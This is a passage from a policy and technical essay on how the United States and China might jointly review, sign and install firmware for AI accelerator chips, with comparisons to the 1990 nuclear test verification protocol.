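A reproducible build closes this gap. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Build tools often insert the date, a folder name or the order in which the computer listed its files, so the two states would fix all of these in advance. They would then build the release separately and compare hashes. If a single bit differed, they would hold the release until the engineers could explain why. Several volunteers who work on Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, already build each release independently and publish signed hashes of the result.

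Geelhood and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for detectors, in which the monitoring party would build its own copy of the program and check it against the host's. With jointly governed firmware, each state makes its own build and neither build is the original, so neither state has to accept the other's file.

A rigged compiler could still add the same hidden function to both builds. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in 1984 how such a compiler could also put the trick back whenever somebody used it to compile a clean version of itself. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling:

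1. Compile the agreed compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the agreed compiler's own binary file, which must have been built from that source by itself.

The program from the first step has different bits from the agreed compiler, because the two compilers translate differently. But it should behave the same way, so the second step should reproduce the agreed compiler exactly. If the result matches, a hidden function could remain only if the second compiler contained the same one. China and the United States could each choose a second compiler that the other had no chance to alter.

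### Two signatures

Each government would then sign the file with its own key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which the manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly, and the processor accepts an update only if every approver has signed it. If each government signs only the file it built itself, the chip repeats the comparison automatically, because signatures on two different files cannot both be valid for the same update.

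The closest treaty precedent for the pair of signatures is the pair of seals on a crate of CORRTEX recorders. The signatures have a wider effect, because they authorise code for every chip of that model rather than protecting a single crate. They are also an input to the chip, so a message concealed in one of them could trigger a hidden switch. The two states therefore have good reason to choose a method that allows only one valid signature for each file.

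Requiring several signatures is ordinary engineering, and The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software safely, already supports it. Sharing that power between rival governments would be unusual, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a closely related idea, training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically, as speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled who would manage the keys or what should happen when one signatory does not respond.

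### Installation and attestation

At a nuclear test site, each party checked its own seals and the host's staff watched the equipment being set up. Nobody can watch the installation of firmware on thousands of chips. Each chip would instead check the signatures, install the release and sign a report of the version it is running. These reports would identify the firmware bit for bit, which no seal can do, but they would cover only the chips that send them. The flexHEG study warns that a state could report some chips as lost in transit and run them with the old firmware in a secret data centre.

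Somebody therefore has to count the chips, but the party being inspected can fake what the inspectors see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of smuggling chips to China. According to the charges, the group showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

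A replica cannot sign an attestation report, so inspectors could walk along the racks with a list of serial numbers and have randomly chosen chips sign a new number on the spot. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, which require a chip's owner to send back particular chips at short notice. They rate this as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. A laboratory could take some of the returned chips apart, which would combine the count with random selection.

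### Rollback protection

Each release carries a version number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept, often in tiny fuses that it can blow but not restore. Once the stored number rises, older releases no longer run.

Without rollback protection, an owner could install the new release, send a genuine attestation report and then return to the old rules. Rollback protection prevents this, but it lets an owner gain by waiting. The flexHEG study describes a state that quietly delays installation until the others have updated, and is then the only one able to break the new rules. A common deadline would help, provided the old version stopped working at that point.

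The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests has no equivalent to the block on older versions, because it treated the earlier configuration as the safe one. Firmware sometimes needs to return to an earlier version too. In January 2018, Intel told computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing an urgent update for its processors because it was making some machines restart unexpectedly. A chip that had already blown fuses to record the new version number could not have gone back. To allow a return, the two states could sign the old code again under a higher number. They could also let chips wait a few weeks before raising the stored number, but the monitoring party would need frequent attestation reports during that time.

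### A four-month review

Under the 1990 protocol, a new component took about 120 days from notice to use if the host used all its time: 30 days' notice, 45 days for approval, and 45 days between delivery of the working sets and installation of the cables. A rejection restarted the first two periods, which raised the total to 195 days even if the builder had a replacement ready the same day.

Software makers work to different deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws, gives a product's maker a fixed time to repair a flaw before the team publishes it. A 2021 directive set deadlines for American federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were already using. Repairs for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processors from Intel and other companies, took much longer.

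| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| 1990 protocol, new component | About 120 days |
| 1990 protocol, new component after one rejection | About 195 days |
| Open Skies, review of a new digital camera | At least 120 days |
| Project Zero's usual deadline | 90 days |
| Project Zero's deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days |
| US federal agencies, flaws that attackers are using | 14 days by default |
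| Spectre and Meltdown, from first report to publication | About 216 days |

Four months is not always too long to wait for a patch, since the companies that knew about Spectre and Meltdown kept them mostly secret for seven months while they worked on repairs. But those companies wanted the flaws repaired. A joint review would give the patch to a rival government's experts, who could work out from it where the flaw is. If the review lasted 120 days, an intelligence agency could spend most of that time exploiting the flaw in the other country's data centres. The host of a nuclear test also learned how its rival's recorder worked, but the recorder was not protecting any of the rival's secrets.

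### Emergency patches

The 1990 protocol gave the host only one day to object to a late change in the wiring diagram, and silence counted as consent.

One day would be fast enough for an emergency patch, but going back to the approved version after an objection, which was safe for a recorder, would restore the flaw the patch was meant to fix. One day is also too short to study new code properly, so if silence counted as consent, a state could slip in a large change by calling it urgent.

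During a normal review, the states could approve several variants of the firmware, each with one feature switched off. If somebody later found a flaw in one of those features, owners could switch to the variant without it, and nobody would have to review new code in a hurry. This works only for features the chip can do without. Rollback protection would also have to treat the variants as equally recent.

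For other flaws, both governments could sign a patch after a quick review but let the approval expire after, say, 30 days unless a full review confirmed it. That would limit how long a malicious patch could falsify records, but it would be little protection against a patch that steals a secret key, because stealing a key takes only a moment.

### Approvals that expire

The flexHEG study's appendix proposes that every firmware release, not just emergency patches, expire after about three months, or after one month for the first versions, when engineers are still finding bugs. A device would lock if its owner had not installed a newer release by then.

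Such lifetimes fit badly with a treaty-style review. If a review takes R days and each release lasts L days, the number of releases under review at any time is:

R / L

If each firmware release takes 120 days to review and expires after 90 days of use, an average of 1.3 releases would be under review at once. If releases expire after 30 days, the average would be four, and engineers would submit the fifth release on the day that chips received the first. The states would need a much faster review or a routine way to extend the current release's lifetime.

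The appendix proposes letting a majority of approvers extend the chips' authorization to run, so that no single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If there are m approvers and an extension needs k signatures, m − k + 1 refusals block it. Majority approval therefore prevents a single-state veto when there are three or more approvers, but with only two, both must sign and either can block the extension.

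| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Who can make the chips lock | Who can keep an old release running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | Only both together | Either |
| Two | Two | Either | Only both together |
| Three | Two | Any two | Any two |

For an agreement between the United States and China alone, both options have serious drawbacks. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old release and go on using it in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a newer release exists. If both signatures are necessary, a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips can refuse to sign, causing its rival's chips to lock.

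The study suggests keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every approval and will not sign two that conflict. This would make secret extensions harder, but each state would have to trust the device that held its rival's key. The study leaves the details to later research.

### Blocking a repair

When every approver has to sign, any of them can also block the repair of a known flaw. A state whose own data centres used the same chips would harm itself by doing this. But if China ran mainly Huawei accelerators, blocking a repair to American-designed chips would do it little harm, and its intelligence agencies might benefit. The threat of retaliation would be stronger if the agreement covered both countries' chips and let each side delay the other's repairs, though this could leave both sets of chips unrepaired.

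Updates could require k of n votes instead of unanimity. A state could then block an update alone only if it held at least n − k + 1 votes. The appendix gives the figure as n − k, which is one too few, because a state with three of ten votes cannot block an update that needs seven. According to the appendix, powerful states are still likely to insist on enough votes to block updates alone, because the others could otherwise vote to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. Smaller states could share one approver position.

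The 1990 protocol also limited vetoes by letting the host reject equipment only on a short list of grounds, which it had to state in writing. By contrast, the United States could refuse to approve Russia's Tu-214ON aircraft in 2018 without naming a defect. An agreement on firmware could adopt the protocol's rule for repairs and keep an unrestricted veto for changes to what owners may compute. The states would then argue about which category a patch belonged to, since tightening a check on the accelerator's records may be both a repair and a new rule.

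The appendix also describes a fallback called a baseline ruleset. When a release expired, the chip would return to simple permanent rules that always allowed small computations. The paper compares this to a bill of rights. A refusal to sign a new release would then stop large AI projects but not the ordinary work of hospitals or small companies. According to the paper, however, a baseline would probably be very hard to build into early devices. The baseline code would also have to be extremely small, because a flaw in it could remain as long as the chip was in use.

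However, the same study notes that some people might welcome vetoes that let AI development continue only with every major state's consent. The case for vetoes is stronger for chips used in research than for chips running services people depend on.

### Replacing the signature scheme

All these arrangements assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

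If a weakness let somebody forge both governments' signatures, chips would run code that neither had reviewed. The states could not correct this with a normal update, for three reasons:

- The release that introduces a new signature scheme has to carry signatures from the old one. It must reach every chip before anyone can forge them, because afterwards a chip cannot tell the genuine release from a false one.
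- In an H100 and many other chips, the code that makes the first check is in read-only memory, so an update cannot change it.
- Attestation reports also rely on signatures. A host could forge reports showing that its chips had switched to the new scheme.

Some proposed designs would be even harder to change. The off-switch blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would have a public key fixed in memory and a circuit built for one type of elliptic-curve signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners have to replace hardware when an algorithm built into it becomes obsolete.

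Governments already face this problem with other equipment. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and decide what to do first about equipment they cannot patch. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Earlier in the year, an executive order moved the deadline for switching federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not need a rival's permission to change their own systems, plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

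Two governments would first have to agree on a replacement signature scheme, and recent research has weakened confidence in some of the candidates. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet used in any production system. In November, the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the attack does not break the standard in practice. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers calculates that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible.

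CIRG nevertheless recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme. On a jointly governed chip, each government could sign every release with two schemes, and the chip would check all four signatures. A forger would have to break both schemes, and if one scheme failed, the other would protect the update that replaced the failed scheme.

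The widely used American signature standard ECDSA and its Chinese counterpart SM2 both rely on elliptic curves, so one discovery could weaken both. Requiring one American and one Chinese signature, the obvious political compromise, might therefore add little protection. Pairing one of them with a hash-based signature might be safer, because that depends only on the strength of a hash function. The NSA already includes hash-based signatures in its suite for firmware. In the versions it chose, each one-time key must sign only once, which is manageable for a few releases a year.

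The announcement also shows how one state might learn of a problem first. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and are withholding their methods. If the weaknesses had affected a signature scheme on jointly governed chips, American officials could have asked China to approve a replacement without saying why, or explained the danger, which would have helped China to forge approvals. They could also have said nothing and used the weaknesses themselves. Replacing the scheme on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone had found a problem, would make a request for a replacement less revealing.

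### Where the comparison with detectors breaks down

Unlike a detector, firmware can shut down a country's computing. If approvals expire, a government can do this without a hidden switch by not signing new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as mainly a political obstacle, since many states would refuse to give anyone else such leverage. It also reports that plans for sharing the power exist only in outline. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

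The two states could jointly govern only the firmware of a monitor that cannot stop the accelerator. They would then avoid sharing the power to stop it, but the accelerator's own firmware would stay under its maker's control.

Treaty instruments were also few and worked briefly, while accelerators number in the millions and run for years. Inspectors have to authenticate each detector separately, because two devices built from the same drawings can differ. The number of chips is less of a problem for firmware, because copies of a file can be identical and one review can cover them all, although a mistake in that review then affects every chip.

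The length of service is a greater difficulty. A chip that runs for four years and receives a release every three months gives a malicious author 16 opportunities. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting past the reviewers, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 15 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and 56 per cent if p is 5 per cent. The CORRTEX teams would also have faced repeated inspections, but they had little reason to redesign a recorder four times a year. Releasing firmware less often would reduce the number of attempts, but it is practical only if the code is small enough to need few repairs.

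Treaty instruments were also much easier to do without than accelerator firmware, since a host that rejected a CORRTEX component could still carry out its nuclear test. A host that distrusts new firmware must keep the old version, accept the new one or switch off machines its companies need. A fallback version would give it a fourth choice. Even so, a country that depends on its rival's chips would find it harder to leave the arrangement than Russia did to leave Open Skies.

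### The dispute over nuclear analogies

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI development on thousands of specialised chips could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control had successfully managed. For this to happen, engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing secrets. States would also have to set up an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

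*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including Baker's, and collects the main objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to find and monitor than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and the technology changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

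Some of these objections are weaker for firmware than for AI in general. Accelerators are physical objects made in a few factories, and a hash identifies a firmware release exactly. The speed of change is a much stronger objection, because a procedure designed for equipment that seldom changed would have to handle new code constantly.

The review also makes a political criticism. Boudreaux and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see AI proposals the same way if they lock in one country's technological lead. China could easily see joint signatures on firmware as such a proposal, since an American company would still design the chips.

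Hatz replies that most of these works do not depend on a close similarity between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what failed and examples of ambitious ideas that governments once took seriously. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear procedure would not work for AI. These are good reasons to study the 1990 protocol, but they do not show that its procedures would work for chips.

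By 2026, the criticism had become more technical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that proposals for AI counterparts to the IAEA and the NPT rely on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form a treaty could use. This is consistent with Baker, who had made better technology a condition of success, but it means that much of the preparation was still missing three years later.

A 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, may be the most relevant to source review. Ding examined cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Reviewing a rival's firmware would require the same kind of cooperation, and the two states would have to repeat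 it with every release.
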